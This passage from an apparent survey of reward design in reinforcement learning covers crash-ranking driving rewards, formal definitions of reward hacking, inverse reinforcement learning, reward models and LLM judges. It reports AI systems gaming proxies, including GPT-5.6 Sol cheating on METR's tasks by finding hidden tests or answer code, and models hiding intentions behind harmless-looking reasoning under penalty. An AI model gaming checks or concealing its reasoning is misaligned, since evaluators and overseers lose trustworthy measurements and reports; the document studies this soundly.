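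In a small example from Knox, a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 if it crashes. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes gets a return of 4 − 1 = 3, while a parked car gets 0. Both rewards have the right sign, but together they rank the drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. A penalty above 4 would correct the order for this drive. If the crash came after 500 steps of progress, the penalty would have to exceed 500, so a penalty that works on a short trip can fail on a long one.

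The table gives the returns that Knox and colleagues estimated for seven of the nine reward functions. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage, a penalty that the car cancels by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. It subtracts up to 2 more if the car leaves its lane.

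| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA, learning that begins by imitating people | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| A roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA, with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City driving in CARLA from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
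| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two rows have the right order. For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The figure −2,342 follows from the reward formula and agrees with the rest of the paper's calculation.

To calculate these returns, Knox and colleagues chose plausible speeds and usually assumed a one-kilometre route where a paper didn't give the length. The returns differ so much that other reasonable assumptions are unlikely to reverse their order. The calculations also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Including it would not fix the seven rewards, because the crash comes at the end of the drive and discounting would shrink its penalty more than the earlier rewards for progress.

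Two limits on the finding are more important. One of the seven papers is about a racing video game, where safety on real roads is irrelevant. The sample also contains only research papers from 2020 and earlier, so it doesn't show what rewards companies use for cars on public roads. The researchers looked at the nine papers they hadn't studied closely and thought a similar proportion would fail, but they didn't calculate the returns.

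They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One reward penalises every lane change, even when the car changes lanes to keep away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### How many crashes does a reward permit?

In every row of the table, a successful drive has the highest return, so a perfect driver would have no reason to crash under any of these rewards. But a learning algorithm doesn't produce a perfect driver, so the designer also needs to know how many completed trips offset a crash under each reward.

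Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom provides a way to find out. If the reward puts the three outcomes in the right order, there is some probability of success $p$ at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the indifference point:

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

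With Knox's figures of 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, $p$ is 50/60, or 5/6, which is the earlier threshold of one crash in six drives.

Knox and colleagues convert $p$ into a distance. At the indifference point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful drives for every crash, and the drive that ends in the crash covers half the route. The distance per collision is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{length of the route}$$

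For $p = 5/6$ and a route of 10 km, this is 5.5 × 10, or 55 km per collision.

They applied the formula to the two rewards that had passed the first test. For the intersection, $p$ is 0.835 and the route is about 20 metres, which gives 0.11 km per collision. For the crowd, $p$ is 0.962 and the route is 40 metres, which gives 1.02 km. For comparison, they multiplied the collision rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of how much the risk increases when a driver of that age is legally drunk. This gives roughly one collision every 2,000 km. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as these drunk teenage drivers would have.

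Crowded streets have more hazards per kilometre than ordinary roads, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but that would hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

The designer could raise the penalty. Suppose the route is 10 km, success still earns 10, and the designer wants a million kilometres between collisions. That is about 100,000 successful drives per crash, so the penalty has to be about a million. A beginner crashes often, so with this penalty it would correctly learn that it is better off parked, and it might never get enough practice to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They object to keeping the penalty small permanently, because the reward defines the task and shouldn't depend on the agent's current skill.

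Some learning algorithms can also shrink large penalties by clipping rewards, which means replacing any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. Knox warns about this using the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a crash subtracts only as much as an arrival adds. With a reward of 0 for parking, the indifference point falls to one half, and the agent may crash on nearly every second drive.

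### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose a designer adds the same number $c$ to the reward at every step. A trajectory of $T$ steps then gains

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

or simply $cT$ without discounting. This is why a constant is harmless when all trajectories have the same length. It is also harmless in tasks that never end, where every trajectory gains $c/(1-\gamma)$. But a drive ends when the car arrives or crashes, so the agent's behaviour affects $T$. A positive constant then pays the agent to keep the task going, and a negative one pays it to finish, by whatever means.

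The car in the earlier example gets 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing, with no discounting. If it is in a traffic jam and needs 80 steps to arrive, waiting has a return of 10 and crashing at once has a return of −50. Suppose the designer now adds −1 per step to encourage the car to hurry. Waiting then has a return of 10 − 80 = −70, while crashing on the next step has a return of −51, so the best policy is to crash. Adding +1 per step instead rewards delay. A car one step from its destination gets 11 if it arrives on the next step and 110 if it drives round the block and arrives on the hundredth.

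In *Door Key*, with a reward of 1 at the exit and a discount factor of 0.99, one can work out exactly how large a constant has to be to do damage. Putting off the exit by one step reduces the discounted exit reward from $\gamma^{T-1}$ to $\gamma^{T}$ and earns the constant once more, discounted to $c\gamma^{T}$. Delay pays if

$$c > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \approx 0.0101$$

Above this value, the best policy is to wait and step onto the exit with the last permitted action. With the earlier constant of 0.02 and a limit of 200 steps, this policy has a return of 1.87, compared with 1.19 for the quickest escape. The agent still escapes every time but takes ten times as long.

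A designer can create the same effect without meaning to add a constant. In the fourth row of the table above, the reward penalizes the car at each step for the gap between its speed and the desired speed. A parked car receives the full penalty at every step until the time limit, which is why its return is −3,711, while a crash subtracts 50 and prevents any further penalties.

### When learning finds the flaw

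Knox and colleagues found these faults by calculation, but often a fault appears only after an agent has learnt to exploit it. In the best-known case, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described in 2016, an agent was learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Skalse and colleagues recount that the boat spun in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track. The designers wanted a good race and used the game's score as a proxy for it.

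Researchers call this reward hacking. Knox and colleagues think the term unfairly blames the agent, which is correctly maximising a flawed reward. To check for such loopholes, they propose that the designer estimate the return of a trajectory containing the bad behaviour and of a version changed just enough to remove it. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward is probably at fault. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* observes that the known cases of reward hacking have typically been harmless.

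Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, an agent could move from $\pi'$ to $\pi$, improve its score on the proxy and do worse at the real task.

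One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe if the robot can only clean each room or leave it. Among the eight possible sets of cleaned rooms, this proxy never scores one set above another that the owner values more.

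Simplifying the weights can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the true values. Suppose the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, while the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy then never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the attic and bedroom together are worth less than the kitchen alone (2.5 against 3), but the proxy scores them higher (2 against 1). The proxy is the same in both cases, so inspecting it alone would not reveal the problem.

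The main theorem removes even the safe cases once policies can be random. Over the set of all such policies, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum of visit counts:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. One can picture each policy as a point with these counts as its coordinates. Each reward function then has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some step raises one return and lowers the other. Because policies can mix actions in any proportion, a small enough step of this kind ends at another policy.

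In the example of the robot whose proxy reward leaves out the kitchen, a policy that cleans only the attic has a return of 1 under both the proxy and the owner's true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, has an average return of 1.9 under the true reward but only 0.9 under the proxy. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

The theorem still applies when the comparison is limited to policies that already do well on the proxy. If the comparison is instead limited to a finite set of policies, at least one useful proxy without reversals exists, though the designer may not have chosen it.

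Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since it counts any reversal, however small, even if no training run would move between the two policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, which requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits, such as the designer's current system. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting test, under which such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy.

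Suppose the base policy tosses a coin to decide whether to clean each room, for an average true return of 1.5. The best policies under the proxy that overlooks the kitchen clean both of the other rooms, so their true return is at least 2. This is not reward hacking by the newer definition, although the pair is hackable according to the theorem. The proxy that rewards only the attic is a problem by both standards, because a robot that cleans only the attic gets the highest possible proxy reward but a true return of 1. The newer definition seems more useful to a designer who wants to know whether training will make things worse, while the theorem is more useful as a warning that two rewards can rank some policies in opposite orders however strongly they are correlated.

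### More capable agents and the same proxy

Whether an agent exploits a flaw in its reward depends partly on how capable the agent is. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to a lower true reward, and in four of those five, the true reward fell sharply at a certain size.

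In one traffic simulation, the designer wants short journeys but rewards the agent for the average speed of all the cars. The agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which can produce a higher average speed. For example, suppose nine cars on the highway slow from 25 to 20 metres per second to let a tenth car in, and all ten then travel at 20. If the tenth car stops on the ramp instead, nine cars travel at 25 and one at 0, for an average of 22.5. The agent gets a higher reward even though the tenth car never finishes its journey.

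In the COVID simulation, the proxy covered health and the economy but left out the political downside of restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see any sign of an outbreak. This policy did well on the proxy because it kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues expected it to be unpopular.

The nine proxies had three types of error. Four used the right attributes with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a lower true reward. Another four measured the goal by the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of journey time, and three of these lowered the true reward. The last measured the right quantity but only near the merge, and it also lowered the true reward. Nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a designer should focus on choosing the right attributes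 before fine-tuning the weights.

Pan and colleagues note that network size is only a rough measure of capability, so they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In a version of Riverraid whose proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. When the agent controlled cars, finer control of their acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

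Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be faulty, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Greater capability sometimes did no harm. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks both flew better and scored more points. Even there, some agents earned the reward by using a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

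Because the change is abrupt, a designer who tests a reward on a small agent and sees good behaviour may get quite different behaviour from a larger one. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have revealed the problem either, because the two were strongly correlated in most of the experiments.

### Language models and their tests

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of large models build proxy rewards from human judgements, the judgements of other AI models or programs that check the answer. Early in training, high scores correspond to real quality. Later, the model may produce outputs that the scoring method was not designed to handle, and superficial features then affect the score more than quality does. This failure is seldom obvious, because the outputs still look good.

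A program that checks answers doesn't depend on anyone's impression, but its reward is still a proxy for the intended behaviour. Suppose a developer wants a model to write code that sorts any list of numbers, and rewards it if the code gives the right result on three test lists. Code that only stores those three results earns the full reward but can't sort any other list.

The clearest recent evidence comes from a test of a finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's new flagship. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the test in June 2026. METR gives models software tasks and calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. There are over 100 tasks, and the longest take a person about a day, according to Transformer's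 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended on passing the tasks' checks, and METR wanted it to pass them by solving the tasks within the rules. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found code that contained the expected answer.

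METR gives no percentage for how often this happened, but says that the detected rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. The effect on the result was large:

| How METR counts the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
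| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. When METR left out the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's system card also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks", as quoted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

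This is evidence about how the model behaves when a program scores its work. It doesn't show which training rewards produced the behaviour, and METR believes the prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

Developers can penalise cheating during training, but only when someone detects it. The penalty is therefore another proxy, and a model can avoid it either by not cheating or by cheating in ways that go unnoticed. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, since OpenAI had been able to detect and report it. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learnt to evade detection.

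## Does learning the reward from people avoid the problem?

A designer who can't write a good formula for driving may still drive well, and someone who can't define a good explanation can often say which of two is better. Several methods therefore use an algorithm to work out a reward from people's demonstrations or judgements.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrated behaviour is optimal and looks for a reward that it maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward.

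Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards qualify. Let $R$ be the list of rewards for all the states, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from each state to each other state. To keep the notation short, write $a_1$ for whatever the expert does in each state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

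in every state. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives this from the rule that an optimal policy takes an action with the highest expected return in each state. The reward for the current state drops out because it is the same whatever the agent does next.

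If the reward is the same number $c$ in every state, every state has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$. No action then leads to a better state than any other, so the left side is zero and the condition holds for every policy. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any demonstration, even one by an agent that only turns left. In a task that can end early, a positive constant favours longer trajectories and a negative constant favours shorter ones, but a reward of zero everywhere still makes every policy optimal.

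Many other rewards also fit. For example, an agent in one of two cells, A and B, can stay or move to the other cell, and the expert moves to B and stays there. The condition then reduces to $r_B \ge r_A$, so the rewards for A and B could be 0 and 1, −1 and 1, or 99 and 100.

The choice of reward matters when the environment changes. In *Door Key*, the quickest route is optimal whether the agent gets only a reward of 1 at the exit or also gets an extra 1 the first time it opens the door. On a new map, the exit might be on the near side of the wall, five actions from the start. An agent with only the exit reward goes straight there, but one with the extra reward makes a detour to the door, because opening it on the twelfth action and reaching the exit on the twentieth gives a return of 1.72 instead of 0.96. An observer can't tell from the original demonstration whether opening the door was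 a goal in itself or only a way to reach the exit.

An algorithm needs further assumptions to choose among the candidates. Ng and Russell prefer a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies this separation by ten, so the designer has to limit the size of the rewards. If the limits are −1 and 1, the rule gives −1 to cell A and 1 to cell B, whether or not the expert disliked A.

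The algorithm must also assume something about the expert's mistakes. Martin, in a lecture also titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people don't always solve the same problem in the same way, and that even one person isn't always consistent. If the algorithm assumes perfect behaviour, it will treat a mistake as a preference.

Another common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer has already listed. Pieter Abbeel and Ng made this assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), using driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs people find hard to write down. Under this assumption, the learner can do as well as the expert without identifying the true weights. For example, if it covers the same distance as the expert, with the same average number of lane changes and near misses, it gets the same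 return for any weights on those three features. The designer no longer has to choose the weights, but still has to choose the features. If the expert also slows down near children and the list has no feature for that, the learner can match the expert on every listed feature without slowing down near children.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Sometimes the designer has a formula that works well wherever they have tried it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats such a formula as evidence about the designer's objective, interpreted in the context they wrote it for. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her training map has none. On a later map with lava, the formula gives lava cells an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive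 through them.

The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that Alice writes, $w^*$ the weights that express what she wants, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals when the robot follows $\tilde w$ on the training map, such as the number of dirt cells it crosses. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

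where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$, given what Alice wrote.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and Alice chooses between two formulas, one that sends the robot across ten cells of dirt and one that sends it across ten cells of grass. If her true reward is −0.1 per cell of dirt and −0.4 per cell of grass, the routes are worth −1 and −4 to her, and the probability that she writes the formula favouring dirt is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-4})$, or about 0.95. If the two rewards are swapped, the probability is about 0.05. A robot that initially considers both possibilities equally likely and sees the formula favouring dirt should therefore be 95% sure that Alice prefers dirt.

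It learns nothing about lava, because neither formula takes the robot across lava on the training map. What Alice wrote is therefore equally likely whether she regards lava as terrible, harmless or wonderful. Suppose the direct route on the later map crosses eight cells of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses sixteen cells of dirt. The table gives the value of each route for three possible weights on lava, with each cell of dirt still subtracting 0.1.

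| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −20.8 | −0.8 | 19.2 |
| Detour | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

If the robot assigns equal probability to the three weights, the direct route has an average value of −0.8. A robot that maximises the average would still drive through the lava, even though it takes its uncertainty into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case. The direct route's worst value is −20.8 and the detour's is −1.6, so the robot takes the detour.

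They tested this on simulated maps where 5% of the cells were lava. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the formula literally. The inference still helped in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each cell. It helped less when Alice based her formula on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target before the robot could treat it as unfamiliar.

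The same method protected against one kind of reward hacking. In training, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain, so Alice's formula could have relied on either. On the test maps, one sensor classified some cells as targets and the other classified them as grass. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice had meant to use, so it went to a cell that both sensors classified as a target.

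Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold. They expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The candidate rewards must also include something close to what the designer wants. If the robot describes terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three expresses Alice's preferences. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes that the robot knows which formulas the designer was choosing among, but designers rarely record the ones they didn't choose.

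The method is best at handling situations the designer never considered. It is less able to handle a designer's misunderstanding of the training environment, because it assumes the designer's mistakes there are random and so can't correct systematic ones.

### Learning a score from comparisons

For many tasks nobody can supply a good demonstration or a first formula, but people can compare two results. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe how developers use such comparisons to train language models. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. It usually does this with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

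$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this probability. If the annotator chose B, training moves the scores closer together.

The finished network then supplies the reward. The language model's action at each step is to choose the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward is 0 until the answer is complete, and then it is the reward model's score. The state contains the prompt and every token so far, so the score can depend on the whole answer. This removes the missing-memory problem that makes some goals impossible to express in a grid.

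The formula assigns a larger score difference when more annotators agree, so a minor error that is easy to notice can lower the score more than a serious one that is easy to miss. If 99% of annotators prefer a correct answer to the same answer with a typing error, the model fits a difference of $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6. A factual error is harder to notice, so perhaps only 73% prefer the correct answer to one with a wrong date, which gives a difference of about 1. The answer with the wrong date then scores 3.6 higher than the correct answer with the typing error, even though no annotator said that a typing error was worse than a wrong date.

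Disagreement between annotators can also produce judgements that no set of scores fits. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences break the transitivity that von Neumann and Morgenstern required, even though each annotator's ranking satisfies it. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, although every annotator has a favourite.

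### Optimising a learned score too far

Optimisation searches for high scores wherever they are, including among answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

Choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest can improve quality at first and then reduce it as the number of answers grows. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets the highest possible score, and the reward model ranks all the others correctly. If the developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the result is usually better than a random answer, and the chance of getting a worthless one is only 1%. With 5,000 answers and the same reward model, that chance is 99.3%.

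Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that this pattern is often unavoidable when developers use a proxy to steer a finished model's answers. True performance rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps improving. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm to find when to stop. Stopping helps, but finding that point requires someone to estimate true quality, which is what the reward model was meant to replace.

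Process reward models, which score each step of an answer separately, can cause another kind of over-optimisation. They are used for tasks such as mathematics, where people or an automatic method label each step. Cheng and colleagues, whose work Yang and colleagues review, trace much of the resulting reward hacking to adding up the scores. Two good steps with scores of 0.9 add up to 1.8. A third, faulty step with a score of 0.1 raises the total to 1.9, so the model gains by adding it. Cheng and colleagues use the lowest score instead of the sum, so the faulty step lowers the reward from 0.9 to 0.1. They found that this substantially reduced reward hacking.

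Other remedies address the reward model's uncertainty, for example by combining the outputs of several reward models. A method called PURM learns a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see where the scores are uncertain. Alice's robot needed a similar measure of its uncertainty about lava. Another method, Cooper, keeps updating the reward model while the language model trains, so that the language model isn't trained against a fixed target. None of these methods corrects an error that most annotators share. If annotators all overlook wrong dates, several reward models trained on their choices will probably show little uncertainty while failing to penalize those errors.

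### Judges and rubrics

Instead of training a reward model on comparisons, a developer can ask a language model to score answers directly. Yang and colleagues describe several versions, in which a stronger model rates the answers, a specialised model such as Prometheus scores them against a rubric, or the model in training judges its own work. DeepSeekMath-V2 does the last of these in a loop, generating a solution, checking it and refining it. In Wang and Xiong's method, one language model produces rules and another checks whether an answer satisfies them.

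A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points for each. It can cover qualities that a simple program can't detect, such as whether an explanation is clear, and the designer can read and revise it without collecting new comparisons. However, the designer is again choosing attributes and weights, this time in sentences. For a question about a severe headache, a rubric might give three points for listing the symptoms that need urgent care, and one point each for plain language, advice to rest and advice to drink water. An answer that earns the three single points but omits the urgent symptoms then scores the same as one that only lists those symptoms. The model can also earn the three points for urgent symptoms by listing every symptom it knows, which would not help the patient.

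A language model used as a judge adds errors of its own. Yang and colleagues report that such judges favour answers because of their position in the prompt or their length, and are not very reliable on factually complex tasks. A developer can largely cancel the position effect by showing each pair in both orders. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better, and a fixed length penalty would reduce the reward for necessary detail as well as for padding.

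Models can also learn to imitate whatever a judge finds convincing. Yang and colleagues warn that a reward for rigorous reasoning may teach a model to insert transition words and logical markers without doing the reasoning. According to a study by Baker and colleagues that they cite, light pressure on a model's written reasoning may improve its performance, but strong penalties for bad reasoning led models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text while the behaviour continued.

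Replacing the judge with people would not solve the problem for creative work, because annotators disagree substantially about what is good. The designer has to decide whose taste counts before writing a rubric that describes it.

### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more basic objection to human ratings in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. An expert who rates a proposed cake recipe is predicting how the cake will turn out. If the agent discovers a better recipe that the expert doesn't appreciate, the low rating discourages the agent from using it, so the agent can't go far beyond what its raters already know. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens afterwards, such as ratings from people who have eaten the cake, exam results for a language tutor, or resting heart rate, sleep and activity for a health assistant.

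A person can provide the reward by reporting what happened after an action instead of predicting what will happen. This helps when experts misjudge what will work, but the reported result can still be a poor proxy for the goal. A pupil can pass a Spanish exam by memorising model answers, and a health assistant can raise the step count by sending someone with a sprained ankle for a walk.

Silver and Sutton recognise that no single measurement would suit a general assistant. They describe a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user then reports dissatisfaction, further training changes which measurements the network uses and how it combines them. The agent maximises the resulting reward, while a slower process adjusts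 that reward to improve the user's feedback. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

When the user complains about the sprained ankle, the network gives less weight to steps. Silver and Sutton argue that if an agent were told to maximise paperclip production, people could likewise change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act independently over long periods.

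The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't say which observations should become rewards in the two-level process, which signal should prevail when two conflict, or how the agent would adapt without drifting from the user's intentions or exploiting the reward. This criticism is fair, because working out these rules is most of the work of designing a reward. User feedback doesn't automatically supply them. If the top-level measure is user satisfaction, an assistant can increase it by flattering the user, and users won't report harm they don't notice.

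In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems may well be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them follow human commands or care about human welfare. In a follow-up post, *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that specification failures will again become a major problem because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. That argument applies less directly to a reward network that learns from what users say, but someone still has to write the network's learning rule and decide which feedback counts as success.

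### The choices that remain with the designer

These methods mainly remove the need to put a number on every trade-off and to define qualities that people recognise more easily than they can describe. With Abbeel and Ng's method, the designer doesn't have to set weights for speed and near misses, and a reward model can learn what a clear explanation looks like without a definition of clarity.

The designer still decides what the reward can take into account. With demonstrations, this depends on the choice of expert and the list of features. With comparisons, it depends on which answers the annotators see and what they notice. With a judge, it depends on the rubric and the judge's biases, and with grounded rewards, it depends on what somebody measures. Mistakes in these choices may be more dangerous than mistakes in the weights, since in Pan and colleagues' experiments, measuring the wrong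 quantity did harm more often.

These choices are also harder to inspect than a formula. Knox and colleagues could calculate from published driving rewards that a crash ranked above a parked car. A reward model has no penalty term to read, so a designer has to test it on examples and can only check for mistakes that someone has thought of. If the comparisons used to train it include no crashes, its score for a crash is as arbitrary as the value of lava in Alice's formula.

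## Why does learning stall when reward is rare?

The exit reward in *Door Key* defines the goal well but gives an untrained agent only zeros to learn from. Minsky described this kind of difficulty in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 survey of the field. He considered problems for which a machine can check whether a proposed solution is right. In principle, the machine can solve any of them by trying every possibility until one passes the check, but in practice there are far too many. He estimated that searching all the paths through a game of checkers involves about $10^{40}$ choices of move, and chess about $10^{120}$.

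### The mesa phenomenon

A machine can do better than blind search if it can measure which failures are closer to success. The standard method, hill-climbing, adjusts many settings to raise a score that depends on them. The machine changes each setting slightly to find out which changes raise the score, steps in the best direction, and repeats until the score stops improving. The work of finding the best direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings, so the method can handle a great many. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are hill-climbers in this sense. The settings are the numbers that define the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and the score is the expected return.

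Minsky thought that for really difficult problems, "finding any significant peak at all" was a more fundamental trouble than stopping at a minor one. A small change to the machine's settings usually makes no difference to the score, and occasionally makes a large one. He called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills, because the landscape is mostly level. A machine that takes small steps across it does "much aimless wandering" and gains little information. Steps long enough to leave the level ground would be too long to count as climbing. Later researchers often call this the plateau problem.

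Learning can stall even when improvements to the policy slightly raise the expected reward. Suppose a beginner in *Door Key* picks up the key in one out of 10 attempts, opens the door in one out of 20 of those, and finds the exit in one out of 50 of the attempts in which it opens the door. It therefore escapes once in 10,000 attempts. If a change to the policy doubles its chance of picking up the key, its chance of escaping rises only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. An algorithm that measures only escapes would need about 120,000 attempts with each policy to see a difference of two standard errors between them.

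In Minsky's model of learning, a Trainer observes the machine and rewards the behaviour it likes. The Trainer doesn't have to know how to solve the problem, only how to recognise success or improvement. If it can recognise only a complete solution, like the code that checks whether the agent is on the exit, the flat ground of a mesa may appear and limit what the machine can learn.

### A lock with twenty choices

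We can calculate how little signal a rare reward gives an agent by using a combination lock as an example. At each of 20 positions, the agent chooses left or right, and only one is correct. A correct choice takes the agent to the next position, while an error resets the lock and ends the attempt. The twentieth correct choice opens the lock and earns a reward of 1.

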